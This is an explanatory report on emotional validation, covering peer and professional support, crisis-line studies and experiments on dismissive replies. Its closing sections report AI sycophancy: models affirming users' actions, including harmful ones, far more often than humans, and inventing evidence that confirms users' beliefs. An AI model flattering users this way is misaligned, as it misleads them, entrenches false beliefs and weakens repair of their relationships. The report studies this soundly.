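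People who chatted with a volunteer improved slightly more than similar people who did not, by an estimated average of 1.6% for depression and 0.6% for anxiety. The researchers then used language classifiers to count the techniques in volunteers' messages and compared the counts with changes in scores among about 25,500 people for depression and 15,200 for anxiety. The table shows the difference in later scores associated with one standard deviation more of each technique. Positive numbers mean worse symptoms.

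| Technique | What the volunteer does | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Restates what the person said | −0.022 | No clear link |
| Emphasising autonomy | Points to the person's freedom to decide | −0.020 | No clear link |
| Affirmation | Highlights a strength or good intention | No clear link | No clear link |
| Interpretation | Shows understanding of the experience | No clear link | No clear link |
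| Seeking collaboration | Shares decisions about the conversation | +0.016 | No clear link |
| Giving information | Offers facts or resources | +0.019 | No clear link |
| Persuading with permission | Argues for something after checking that this is welcome | +0.022 | +0.033 |
| Emotional reaction | Expresses warmth or concern | +0.028 | +0.048 |

The last row is weak evidence that warmth harms people. Yang and colleagues' example of an emotional reaction is "I'm so sorry that you experienced this", which expresses sympathy but does not tell the person that the feeling makes sense. Interpretation, which is closer to validation, had no clear link with either score. All the differences are also tiny, at most a twentieth of a point on a six-point scale.

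Volunteers could also be expressing more concern to people who are already getting worse. Yang and colleagues controlled for people's earlier scores and for negative language in their messages, but these controls may miss major changes in people's lives between the two tests.

Evidence from other services is mixed on whether helpers do this. In *Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Empathy*, a study of helpline counsellors' voices, counsellors showed more empathy to callers at higher risk of suicide. *Association of machine learning rated supportive counseling skills with psychotherapy outcome* reports that therapists showed less empathy to clients who started therapy with worse symptoms.

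The therapy study also found a pattern among professionals similar to the one among volunteers. Therapists who used more open questions and reflections had clients whose symptoms fell further, while empathy had no significant link with improvement. But among clients of the same therapist, those who received more questions and reflections did no better than the others, so therapists who reflect often may simply be better in other ways. The results for neither group suggest that adding more warm statements would reduce symptoms.

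### What researchers heard on crisis lines

Crisis lines allow a more direct comparison, because volunteers and professionals answer the same kinds of call. The psychologist Brian Mishara and colleagues listened in on 2,611 calls to 14 American centres for *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention* (2007). They rated what helpers did and how callers changed between the start and end of the call.

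*Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) summarises the results for 1,431 of these calls. By the end of a single call, observers rated 52.3% of callers as less confused and more decided about what to do next, 48.7% as less helpless, and 40% as more hopeful.

A companion paper, *Which Helper Behaviors and Intervention Styles Are Related to Better Short-Term Outcomes in Telephone Crisis Intervention?* (2007), linked the changes to what helpers did. Calls tended to end better when helpers showed empathy and respect, were supportive and made good contact, and worked on the problem with the caller. Active listening, which is largely reflecting and clarifying, had no significant link with better outcomes. Callers in crisis seem to have benefited from both acceptance and practical help, much as dialectical behaviour therapy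 would predict, but the study was observational and cannot show that the helpers' behaviour caused the change.

An earlier study by Mishara and Daigle, *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers*, categorised the replies of 110 volunteers in 617 calls. Depressed mood lifted in 14% of the calls and suicidal urgency fell in 27%. The calls were fairly directive overall, and among them, a larger share of nondirective replies in the style of Carl Rogers was associated with larger falls in depression. The evidence therefore doesn't simply count against listening, which may help most when the helper also gives the call some direction.

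In Mishara, Daigle and colleagues' *Comparison of the effects of telephone suicide prevention help*, American centres staffed entirely by volunteers showed more empathy and respect than centres with professional staff, and assessed risk more often. This gives little support to the idea that professionals correct peers' mistakes, but the researchers made the comparison after the fact, and the centres may have differed in training, management or callers.

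The same project included a study in Quebec. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a review, reports that volunteers and paid staff there did not differ overall in outcomes, but helpers with more than 140 hours of experience did better. Practice on the phones may matter more than a professional qualification, although crisis-line volunteers are only a borderline case of peer supporters.

Helpers also failed to ask about suicide in 723 of the 1,431 monitored calls. They knew that 159 callers were considering suicide and had settled on a method, but asked only 30 of them whether an attempt was already under way. Joiner and colleagues point out that researchers have found similar failures among mental health professionals and primary care physicians.

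Asking people about risk need not make them feel less supported. In follow-up interviews reported in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025), nearly 98% of suicidal callers to the American national line said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves. Callers who thought the counsellor had connected with them, solved problems with them and attended to their safety were more likely to find the call effective. These are callers' own recollections, and people who felt helped may remember the counsellor more kindly.

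### Which differences come from the role

Some differences between a peer's reply and a professional's come from their jobs, most clearly from the duty to assess risk, though that duty does not always depend on having a licence. Under the policy described in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016), helpers at American crisis centres must judge whether a caller is in imminent danger. They may send emergency services without the caller's consent if there is no less invasive way to save the caller's life. A volunteer on that line has a duty that a peer supporter in an ordinary chat room may not have. The professionals in Sim's study recognised this and did not expect peer supporters to assess risk formally.

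What counts as a good reply also depends on whether the helper will speak to the person again. A psychologist who sees a client every week can leave a problem open and return to it later, or notice that repeated comfort is making the client more dependent. Samaritans offers one-off support, although many people call repeatedly (*Talk Time Differences Between Interregional and Intraregional Calls to a Crisis Helpline*). A helper who expects never to speak to the person again has more reason to offer a practical suggestion before the conversation ends. But in brief volunteer chats, Yang and colleagues found no link between returning to a familiar volunteer and changes in depression or anxiety.

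Professionals also have more supervision. Hsu, Shah and colleagues (2025) write in *Helping the Helper* that online peer counsellors often lack any systematic supervision, especially during difficult conversations, and may develop inappropriate habits without knowing it. A supporter who types "Thanks for sharing" after every disclosure may never be told that it sounds empty. The organisation could do more about this than the supporter could.

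Shared experience is the peer's main advantage. A peer who has lived through a psychiatric admission can say "I was frightened too", which is evidence that the fear is not bizarre. A psychologist without that history cannot honestly say it, and neither can an AI system with a "friend" persona. But the disclosure still has to fit the other person. One professional thought the reply "I am just like you too" failed because it shifted attention away from how low the client seemed.

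Guessing wrongly at feelings, asking three questions at once and overlooking a possible reference to suicide are failures of skill in any role. Premature advice often is too. *Youth supporting youth online* reports that @ease, a Dutch service where young people support other young people, trains its supporters in active listening and allows appropriate self-disclosure, but discourages advice. A supporter there who offered early solutions would be going against the peer service's own training.

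Helpers trained in a technique may still use it poorly. In *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, counsellors who learned motivational interviewing applied the right techniques, but could not use them strategically enough to get people to voice many reasons for change. A common scoring system that records only the helper's behaviour would have rated their work favourably. Measuring validation by counting validating sentences has the same problem.

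### Whether clinical norms apply to peers

Advocates of peer support object to professionals grading peers by clinical standards. An influential 2001 definition by Shery Mead, David Hilton and Laurie Curtis describes peer support as resting on respect, shared responsibility and "mutual agreement of what is helpful". On that view, the two people in the conversation decide whether a reply is good, and an outside expert who scores the transcript has misunderstood the relationship. Peers also treat lived experience as a form of expertise, so a professional who marks down a personal story as a distraction may be penalising what the support seeker came for.

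Sim and colleagues also note that professional models of therapeutic communication developed largely in Western psychology and favour putting feelings into words and exploring them at length. In Singapore, where many people value emotional restraint and indirectness, a practical suggestion or a brief check-in may be an accepted way of showing care, and someone from that background might find extended emotional validation wordy or uncomfortable. A reply that the professionals recorded as premature advice could therefore be suitable, and the researchers explicitly decline to treat the professionals' judgments as a definitive standard.

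The clinical reply is strongest on safety. A person who hints at suicide may be in danger, and a peer's good intentions do not reduce that danger. Joiner and colleagues argue that asking persistently about suicidal thoughts and plans, and about what holds the person back, is the most effective way to reduce a caller's isolation and despair. They reject the idea that such questions interrupt support. Their argument rests on clinical judgment, not a trial, but it fits Gould's finding that callers valued both connection and attention to safety.

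Clinicians can also answer that many of their criticisms do not rest on clinical norms. One of Sim's reviewers objected to advice-heavy replies because they conflicted with the principles of peer support. The US federal competencies for peer support require peer workers to recognise threats to safety. If a supporter guesses a person's feelings wrongly, that person has reason to complain under clinical or peer-support standards.

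The advocates have the better case on self-disclosure, informal reassurance and brief, practical care, where a reply can depart from counselling technique and still validate someone well. Their case is much weaker on missed danger and invented feelings. Early advice is harder to judge, because it may be hasty in one conversation and what the person wanted in another.

Support seekers' opinions should carry weight in that argument, but they cannot settle all of it. Hsu and colleagues cite a survey of users of 7 Cups, a volunteer chat platform, in which those who had previously had psychotherapy rated the volunteers' support as equally helpful. The ratings are good evidence that these users valued the conversations, but not that their symptoms improved as much as they would have in therapy, or that the volunteers were right about what they affirmed.

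## When too little validation makes distress worse

The professionals who reviewed peer supporters' chats mostly complained about too little validation, but the client in those chats was a language model. Experiments on people are more informative about dismissive replies, and suggest that such replies can keep people agitated and make them less willing to engage, at least for a few minutes. There is weaker evidence that validation calms people more than no reply.

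### How a dismissive reply feeds distress

The woman whose manager criticised her report might tell a friend that she feels humiliated and cannot sleep. The friend replies, "It was one meeting. Nobody will remember it by Friday." He may be right, but she now has to cope with both the criticism and a friend who does not see why it hurt, so she may well become more upset.

She might then escalate by saying that the whole office was laughing at her, hoping he will take her seriously. She might withdraw, tell him to forget it and keep the next bad day to herself. Or she might doubt her own perception and decide that a normal person would not mind.

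People who escalate tend to be dismissed again. Erikson (2011), in *Evaluating the Effect of Interpersonal Responding on Emotional Sensitivity and Reactivity*, describes a cycle in which strong emotion leads people to express themselves inaccurately, listeners answer with something like "You're overreacting", and the emotion grows stronger. If the woman says that the whole office was laughing, her friend can truthfully answer that it was not, but his first reply prompted the exaggeration that now seems to justify dismissing her again. Similarly, Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues (2016), in *The Power of Invalidating Communication*, note that when a doctor calls patients' symptoms normal without engaging with their worries, the patients may describe more symptoms to make the doctor listen.

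A reply can also ignore a feeling without denying it. The friend might send five tips for writing better reports, much as some of the peer supporters in Singapore offered practical steps too early. Advice is not always the problem, though. Reynolds (2020), in *When a friend is upset, validating their feelings could be the best*, describes research by Xi Tian and colleagues, who argue that friends need to feel validated whether the helper gives advice or only listens.

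Linehan's biosocial theory, the basis of DBT, describes the same cycle over a childhood. In Erikson's summary, some children notice emotional events sooner than others, react more strongly and take longer to calm down. The people around them may fail to understand these reactions and respond with criticism, blame or silence. The child then becomes more reactive, which makes further invalidation more likely. Linehan proposes that years of this can produce the pervasive difficulty in managing emotion that marks borderline personality disorder.

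Erikson adds that invalidation can be warm. Her example is "fragilizing", or kindly supporting behaviour that harms the person, which is closer to over-validation. Warm replies can therefore keep the cycle going too.

### Experiments on a few minutes of feedback

Shenk and Fruzzetti tested the first part of this cycle in *The impact of validating and invalidating responses on emotional reactivity* (2011). They gave 70 students stressful mental arithmetic, then either validated or invalidated how the students felt about it.

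Two later summaries of the results agree that invalidated students ended up more agitated than validated ones, but differ on whether validation made students feel better. *The who and what of validation* (Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2022) reports that invalidating feedback raised students' negative feelings, heart rate and skin conductance, a measure of sweating that increases with arousal. Among students who received validating feedback, heart rate fell, negative feelings did not change significantly, and skin conductance still rose, though less steeply. Erikson, whose doctoral adviser was Fruzzetti, reports that validation reduced both physical and self-reported arousal, while invalidation kept arousal high.

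A difference between validated and invalidated groups could arise because validation helps, because invalidation hurts, or both. To find out which, Greville-Harris and colleagues added a group that received no feedback. They gave 90 healthy volunteers three rounds of arithmetic that nobody could finish in the time allowed. After each round, two of the groups told an experimenter how they felt, and the experimenter responded for about two minutes. One group heard validating replies, such as "I felt exactly the same way when I did the task", and the other heard invalidating ones, such as "nobody else has said that they felt that way". The no-feedback group typed their feelings into an online form.

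| Measure | Validating replies | No reply | Invalidating replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt validated (1 to 5) | 4.75 | 4.18 | 2.26 |
| Felt safe during the task (1 to 4) | 3.83 | 3.77 | 3.27 |
| Number unwilling to take part again | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The invalidated group's heart rates also rose over the session relative to those of the other two groups. In video recordings of 42 participants, people who received invalidating replies smiled less and turned away from the experimenter more than people who received validating ones, which is some evidence of withdrawal.

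Validation did little better than no response. The validated group felt more understood than the group with the form, but no safer, and the two groups did not differ significantly in heart rate or negative feelings. Greville-Harris and colleagues conclude that avoiding invalidation may matter more than adding validation. This fits most of their measures, but the invalidated group did not report significantly more negative feelings than the group with the form. Unlike the other two groups, the group with the form did not have to talk to a stranger about failing at arithmetic, which may be why they had lower skin conductance than both.

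The volunteers were also unlikely to need much validation. Greville-Harris and colleagues excluded anyone with a current or past psychological disorder, and anyone with more than mild anxiety or depression. Silence might be much harder to bear for a person in real distress than for a healthy student who had just failed an impossible sum.

### Whether it matters which emotion the person feels

Kuo and colleagues asked whether validation works equally well for every emotion. Their 126 students listened to two recordings and imagined themselves in each scene. In one, a mother expressed disappointment over low exam marks, and in the other, the listener made serious mistakes in a job interview. After each recording, the students rated twelve emotions, and a computer picked the strongest and displayed a message about it for ten seconds. The validating message said that 90% of others had reported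 similarly, and the invalidating one said only 10% had. Every student received both messages, one after each recording, and turned a dial throughout to show how they felt, from 0 (very negative) to 9 (very positive).

Students felt better after the invalidating message. Their average rating rose from 4.34 to 5.46, while the rise after the validating message, from 4.07 to 4.21, was not statistically significant. Kuo and colleagues suggest that the invalidating message may have been a relief after the unpleasant recording, or that it surprised or interested the students. The message may also have been a poor imitation of invalidation. Learning that few others felt ashamed might make a student feel odd, but it does not tell them that the shame was wrong, and some people may enjoy being unusual.

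Among students who felt mainly shame or sadness, those who generally had more difficulty managing their emotions improved more after the validating message. Among students who felt mainly fear, those with more difficulty improved less. Kuo and colleagues think shame may ease when people learn that others share it, whereas hearing that others are afraid too may seem to confirm the danger. They did not correct statistically for running several analyses, so these patterns need replication.

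They had also expected validation to make angry people feel worse, because anger often comes with certainty and an urge to confront someone. Only eight students reported anger or disgust as their strongest emotion before the validating message, too few to test the idea properly. Three other experiments, described in Ohio State University's *The power of validation in helping people stay positive*, focused on anger. Students wrote for five minutes about a time when they had been intensely angry, then told an experimenter about it. The experimenter validated some students' anger with replies such as "Of course you'd be angry about that" and dismissed the anger of others. Positive feelings and overall mood fell further in the students whose anger was dismissed. Negative feelings did not differ significantly between the groups, so validating anger did not appear to make it worse.

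### Validation in real therapy sessions

Therapy clients discuss their own problems with someone they already know. In *The within-person effects of validation and invalidation on in-session changes in affect*, Benitez, Cheavens and colleagues (2019) asked 52 clients how validated and invalidated they had felt in their third to seventh sessions. Clients had fewer negative feelings after sessions in which they felt more validated than usual, and more after sessions in which they felt more invalidated than usual. Positive feelings did not change with either. Among clients with more features of borderline personality disorder, feeling validated went with a drop in negative feelings, as Linehan's theory would predict.

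Comparing each client's sessions with one another rules out the explanation that cheerful people rate their therapists more kindly. It does not show whether the distress or the feeling of being dismissed came first within a session, because a client who leaves feeling terrible may look back on ordinary remarks as dismissive.

The kind of validation may also matter more than the amount. In a DBT training clinic, researchers coded therapists' use of Linehan's six levels of validation in 121 sessions with 35 clients. How often therapists validated overall was not significantly related to changes in clients' emotions. More frequent use of the higher levels was associated with more positive and fewer negative feelings, while more frequent use of the lower levels was associated with fewer positive feelings. Radical genuineness, the sixth level, was associated with improvement in both positive and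 negative feelings.

Explaining a reaction by its causes, the fourth level of validation, was associated with more negative feelings. This may be because talking about a painful past hurts, even when the explanation is correct and useful, or because clients feel that the therapist is blaming their history for a reaction that present events justify. The study was correlational, so therapists may also have turned to the past when clients were most upset. Still, the results don't support a rule that helpers should simply validate more often.

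### From minutes to years

None of these experiments can show that dismissive replies do lasting harm. A faster heartbeat during an arithmetic test is a sign of arousal, and the person may have recovered by the time they got home. The experimenter was usually a stranger the participant had no reason to trust or depend on. Researchers cannot ethically invalidate a vulnerable child for years, so the evidence on long-term effects comes from surveys and people's memories.

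Those surveys find that people who feel invalidated are more distressed. In *Perceived Emotional Invalidation, Psychological Distress and Relationship Satisfaction in Couples*, Brandão (2024) surveyed 240 Portuguese couples. Men and women who more often felt that others dismissed or misunderstood their emotions had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress. But Brandão questioned everyone only once, and distress may also make people more likely to feel dismissed.

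Some evidence supports that second explanation. Forest, Sigler and colleagues, in *Self-esteem's impacts on intimacy-building*, review research in which people told a romantic partner about failing at a laboratory task. People with low self-esteem saw less support in their partner's response than people with high self-esteem did, although independent observers saw no such difference. In other studies, however, observers agreed that listeners were less responsive to people with low self-esteem. So only some people who feel dismissed are misreading the reply.

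In one study, college students' general sense of being invalidated accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their symptoms of generalised anxiety. But when the researchers gave students a single validating or invalidating response, the two groups reported similar levels of distress. Perhaps invalidation does harm through repetition, or perhaps anxious people notice and remember it more.

*Recalled Parental Emotion Socialisation and Psychological Distress* found that adults who remembered their parents invalidating their emotions were more distressed. Of the attitudes to emotion that the researchers measured, a tendency to judge one's own emotions negatively explained the most of this link. This fits the idea that people who are often told their feelings are wrong learn to judge them the same way. However, distress may also lead adults to remember their parents less favourably.

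The meta-analysis *The relationship between childhood adversity and affective instability across psychiatric disorders* found only a small association between childhood adversity and unstable emotions. Emotional abuse had the strongest link with two of the measures of instability, but abuse usually involves much more than dismissive replies. Only two of the studies took account of socioeconomic status, age and gender together. None followed children over time, which makes it hard to separate the effects of an invalidating family from those of the child's temperament or of genes the child shares with the parents.

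Erikson tested the theory more directly by giving 130 people with varying degrees of borderline features either validating or invalidating feedback during stressful arithmetic. The participants then watched faces change gradually from neutral to emotional and identified each emotion as soon as they could. Those with more borderline features took longer to recognise the emotions, but only among people who had received invalidating feedback.

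Erikson sees general support for Linehan's theory in these results, but they support it only partly. The theory describes people who detect emotion unusually quickly, and these participants were slower. People with more borderline features also reacted more strongly to the task whichever feedback they received, so a strong reaction did not require invalidation in the moment. Slower recognition could still matter in a real argument, where someone who has just felt dismissed might take longer to notice that the other person looks sorry.

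### Why cheering someone up can misfire

A helper can under-validate someone while trying to be kind. The psychologist Denise Marigold and colleagues studied how people with low self-esteem respond when friends try to cheer them up. They compared positive reframing (offering a more optimistic interpretation) with what they called negative validation (telling people that their bad feelings are reasonable in the circumstances). The New York Times' *When Negativity Is What We Need* gives "at least you learned something" as an example of reframing and "you must have had a hard time dealing with that" as one of negative validation.

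Marigold and colleagues found no evidence that positive reframing helped people with low self-esteem, who usually preferred negative validation. According to Medical Xpress' *Not everyone wants cheering up, new study suggests* (2014), people who tried to cheer up a friend with low self-esteem often felt worse about themselves afterwards and thought the conversation had gone badly.

Forest and colleagues describe how such conversations can damage a friendship over time. People with low self-esteem tend to expect rejection, so they often ask for support indirectly, for example by sulking instead of explaining what is wrong. Listeners miss the request or respond with criticism, and constant complaints can make them resentful. The person with low self-esteem then has more reason to expect rejection and says less next time. This is the withdrawing version of the cycle Erikson describes, and it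 can happen without either person intending harm.

Marigold says people with low self-esteem prefer negative validation because they want loved ones to see them as they see themselves. That is no reason for a helper to agree that a friend is worthless. A man who has failed his driving test for the third time might say, "I'm useless at everything." His friend can say that a third failure must be miserable without accepting that he fails at everything. She can save any remark about the test being valuable experience until he asks what to do next.

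Marigold's findings concern people with low self-esteem, and others may welcome help seeing the positive side of a problem. Forest and colleagues suggest that partners could ask each other which kind of support they prefer. A helper who asks has less need to guess someone's self-esteem from a few sentences.

### When the cause of the distress is real

Offering a different interpretation is most likely to invalidate people when their own is correct. In Psychiatric Times, psychologists Sloan and Cohen describe a Black patient who is frightened by police killings and says, "I cannot go anywhere near police." A therapist looking for distorted thoughts might ask whether the police have ever threatened the patient's own life. Sloan and Cohen call this response inherently invalidating because it treats a fear based in structural racism as a mistake in the patient's reasoning. They also warn that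 encouraging the patient to spend time near police officers, as a therapist might for an irrational fear, could put the patient in danger.

Asking patients whether they have experienced what they fear need not be invalidating. A therapist who has first said that the fear makes sense might ask this to learn whether something had happened to the patient. A therapist who asks it straight away implies that a fear is justified only if the feared thing has already happened to the person.

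In Sloan and Cohen's other main example, a transgender girl expects other pupils to bully her if she uses the school toilets. She eats and drinks little so that she can avoid them, and has developed urinary tract infections. Sloan and Cohen recommend telling her that her fear is understandable, and adding, "I think a lot of others in your shoes would avoid public restrooms." This is probably true. Her fear passes Linehan's test of grounding in fact, but her avoidance fails the test of effectiveness because it is making her ill. If the therapist says nothing more, the girl could take the remark as approval of a harmful solution. The therapist could validate the fear and then work with her and the school to find a toilet she can use safely.

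A fear can also outlast the conditions that once justified it. Sloan and Cohen describe a gay veteran who had to hide his sexual orientation while serving in the US military. He still hid it from his doctors at the Department of Veterans Affairs because he thought he would lose his benefits if they knew, which was no longer true. A therapist who knows the rules can explain why he learned to be afraid and still tell him that his benefits are safe.

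Validating victims of abuse sometimes means disagreeing with them. Many blame themselves, and *Trauma-and-Violence-Informed Care for Victim-Survivors of Domestic, Family and Sexual Violence*, a synthesis of research with service providers, gives an example of a supportive statement that begins "This isn't your fault." The statement contradicts the victim's view of who is to blame, but it supports their sense that the violence was wrong, which they may have stopped trusting. Providers in 16 of the studies described compassion and validation as fundamental to effective support, though this is their professional opinion and not a measure of how the victims fared.

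Words may not be enough when someone needs practical help. Sloan and Cohen imagine a person whose shopping bag splits outside a supermarket. A passer-by who says "That must be so frustrating" and walks on has validated the feeling but hasn't helped pick up the groceries. Sloan and Cohen call this kind of help functional validation, meaning action that shows a person that their problem matters. A school makes the same mistake if it tells a bullied pupil that her fear is understandable but does nothing about the bullies.

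### AI replies that dismiss or deflect

None of the experiments on validation described above used a conversational AI system. Kuo's came closest because software chose the messages, and the invalidating message did not upset people. But that message was a percentage shown on a screen for ten seconds, which is very different from a chatbot that has answered someone's messages for an hour. The result therefore gives little reason to think that a dismissive chatbot would not upset people.

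Participants who typed into Greville-Harris's online form got no response, yet they felt almost as safe as people who had received validation, and much more understood than people whom an experimenter had contradicted. If this holds for AI, a system that tells a grieving user to look on the bright side could do worse than one that says very little. In that case, an AI system's first priority should be to avoid denying reasonable feelings, ahead of sounding warm. Stock phrases are a smaller fault, but they can still leave a person feeling unheard.

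Crisis messages are harder to judge. Suppose a user writes, "Since my brother's funeral I can't see the point of getting up." If the system replies only that it cannot help and gives a helpline number, it has ignored her grief, and she may conclude that she was wrong to mention it. But she may be in danger, and a helpline can do things that a chatbot cannot. Giving the number can be what Sloan and Cohen call functional validation, because it is one of the few useful things the system can do, but it becomes a deflection if the system does not also respond to what she wrote.

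A better reply would say that it makes sense for everything to feel pointless after losing a brother, and ask her directly whether she is thinking of ending her life. It would then give the number, explain why a person there might help, and leave her free to keep talking. If she says she is in immediate danger, the number should come first and the reply should be short.

An AI system also can rarely check whether the cause of someone's distress is real. A user may write that her partner reads her messages and tracks her phone. If the system suggests that he is probably just worried about her, it may be explaining away abuse. It can instead say that anyone would feel watched if a partner did that, and ask whether she feels safe, without judging his motives.

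A deflecting reply may also make the next conversation more dangerous. Forest and colleagues report that people with low self-esteem feel safe disclosing online but hold back unless a listener seems responsive. A user who receives only a helpline number every time she sounds sad might stop mentioning her worst thoughts, which would make an emergency harder for the system to recognise.

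## When a reply agrees with the interpretation as well as the feeling

A helper who tries hard not to dismiss someone can too readily accept the person's whole account. Suppose a man says his brother talked their mother into changing her will, and he will never speak to his brother again. The helper replies, "Of course you're furious. He manipulated her, and you owe him nothing." She validates his anger, but she also agrees with his interpretation and his plan to cut off his brother, without having heard from the brother or the mother.

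The man may be right about the will, but he came with a suspicion, and the reply looks like a second opinion in his favour. If he now feels certain, he has less reason to ask his mother what she wanted, and trying to make peace with his brother will seem pointless.

### Why agreement makes people more certain

How much a helper's agreement should change someone's mind depends on how often the helper would have agreed if that person were wrong. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that his brother manipulated their mother. If a careful listener agrees with people 80% of the time when they are right and 20% of the time when they are wrong, her agreement should make him 80% sure. He should stay at 50% if the listener agrees with people 95% of the time whether they are right or wrong, because her agreement is not evidence either way. If he mistakes this listener for a careful one, he will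 become too confident that his brother manipulated their mother.

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user more than is warranted. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that a sycophantic chatbot can make even an ideal reasoner confident of something false. It also notes that chatbots often please users by inventing evidence for what those users already think. A user who has learned to discount a chatbot's praise may still believe the evidence it invents.

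### What therapists mean by collusion

Therapists use "collusion" to mean something less deliberate than a secret agreement to deceive someone. Deliyanidis, Stiefel and colleagues (2024), in *Focus on the blind spots of clinician-patient interactions*, trace this meaning to psychoanalytic work on couples. Their working definition is that people collude when they share an unresolved issue that they are not aware of, and act it out together instead of facing it. The paper's example is a husband and wife who had both been neglected as children. He constantly sought attention and she constantly gave it, and neither questioned this until she fell ill and he could not look after her.

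A helper who once fell out with her own brother over money might be too quick to condemn the brother of the man she is helping. They could spend an hour on the brother's greed and never mention that the mother's choice may have hurt her son. Peer supporters may be particularly prone to this, because the shared experience that lets them say "I felt that too" can also lead them to overlook the same things. Professionals collude too, and Deliyanidis and colleagues recommend supervision as a remedy, but many online peer counsellors don't have it.

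Doctors tend to use the word "collusion" more loosely. Deliyanidis and colleagues reviewed 80 publications on collusion in medicine, only 20 of them empirical studies. Most define it as withholding information, as when a cancer patient doesn't ask about the prognosis and the doctor doesn't raise it. Others apply it to doctors who agree to a patient's unjustified request for sick leave. In each case, people are avoiding anxiety or another painful feeling. *Sabotage, feeding and collusion after bariatric surgery*, a paper on patients' relationships after weight-loss surgery, cites the view that collusion is a mild form of negative support that keeps a conversation going, avoids conflict and often reflects kindness.

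The psychoanalytic definition fits an AI system only if the system has an unconscious to share, but the looser description, agreement that avoids conflict, can fit its replies without any assumption about its inner life.

### How to respond to a delusion

The difference between feeling and belief is especially clear in a delusion, because the belief is false but the fear it causes is real. Clinicians were once wary of discussing delusions with patients, partly because they feared that going along with a delusion would make the illness worse. Current guidance encourages clinicians to discuss a patient's delusion but rules out agreeing with it.

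Mental Health First Aid International's *Psychosis* (2019) advises members of the public to empathise with how the person feels without confirming or denying the belief. They should not pretend to agree, and should not argue or try to reason the person out of the belief. NSW Health's *How can I communicate with someone experiencing psychosis?* also tells support workers to validate the person's distress and not to judge or challenge what the person believes. Rethink Mental Illness' *How to support someone experiencing psychosis?* offers a model reply: "I can see this feels very real and frightening for you."

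Helpers can share their own view. The first-aid guidelines suggest accepting that the person hears voices and adding, "it's not like that for me". If the person is paranoid, the helper should say that she herself sees no threat and offer to stay.

González-Rodríguez and Seeman (2020), in *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder*, give the example of a patient with a delusion of theft who accuses the nurses of stealing. Staff can say how terrible it is not to find something you want, without agreeing that a nurse took it. González-Rodríguez and Seeman suggest answering "Do you believe me?" with "I can certainly see your distress." This answer is true but avoids the question, and a suspicious patient may well notice. The wording in the first-aid guidelines is more direct.

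The case against arguing rests partly on a small study, described by González-Rodríguez and Seeman, of recorded meetings between five psychiatrists and 14 of their patients. When psychiatrists challenged a patient's logic or suggested other explanations, the patient often became defensive. A delusion may also meet a need. One of González-Rodríguez and Seeman's own patients believed that someone loved her, realised after taking antipsychotic medication that this was untrue, and attempted suicide.

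None of this is strong evidence that the recommended replies work. González-Rodríguez and Seeman say that clinicians have validated their recommendations only in individual patients and families, and call for more rigorous trials. The first-aid guidelines rest on expert consensus. According to *Offering mental health first aid to a person experiencing psychosis*, two expert panels agreed on the guidelines' 325 statements.

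Only part of this guidance applies to ordinary disputes. Clinicians define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence, so arguing with it is usually futile. The man with the brother may simply lack information, so a helper can reasonably ask what makes him think his mother was manipulated. The helper still shouldn't pretend to agree with him, just as with a delusion.

### How often AI models side with the user

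The largest study of this fault in AI replies is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). The researchers first gave 11 AI models three sets of messages and counted how often the models affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. They did not count replies that took no clear position.

| Messages | Number | Models affirmed the action | Humans affirmed the action |
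|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | About 87% | 39% |
| Posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | 47% | No comparison |

Cheng and colleagues summarise their result as AI affirming users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% figure is a gap in percentage points, so on general advice the models affirmed users more than twice as often as humans did. The human figure for the Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers chose only posts where the community had sided against the writer. The models included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family, which newer models have replaced, so these rates may not describe current systems.

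Cheng and colleagues' measure of sycophancy includes some replies that disagree with what the user says. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", they count the reply as sycophantic because it affirms the user. The same reply might be accurate for someone who is depressed and blames herself for things that were not her fault. The count therefore cannot show which affirmations a particular person needed.

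### What agreement did to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In each, some participants received replies that endorsed the user's actions and others received replies that disapproved of them. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, take the initiative to improve things or change their own behaviour.

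In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from Reddit. The community had judged the writer of each to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI model in an eight-round live chat. Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026) describes these as conflicts in which participants may have been in the wrong, such as a misunderstanding with an ex or a friend. The agreeable model in the chat endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

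The table shows how ratings differed between people who received agreeable replies and people who received disapproving ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 points (62%) | −1.34 points (28%) |
| Imagined dilemma, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 points (43%) | −1.04 points (21%) |
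| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they knew more about the conflict than they could have learned from a short description. The effects were still clear after one conversation. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones.

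A friendly tone made no significant difference to either rating. The harm therefore came from what the reply endorsed, and a helper would not avoid it by sounding less friendly. People trusted a reply labelled as AI-written less than one labelled as human-written, but it influenced them just as much.

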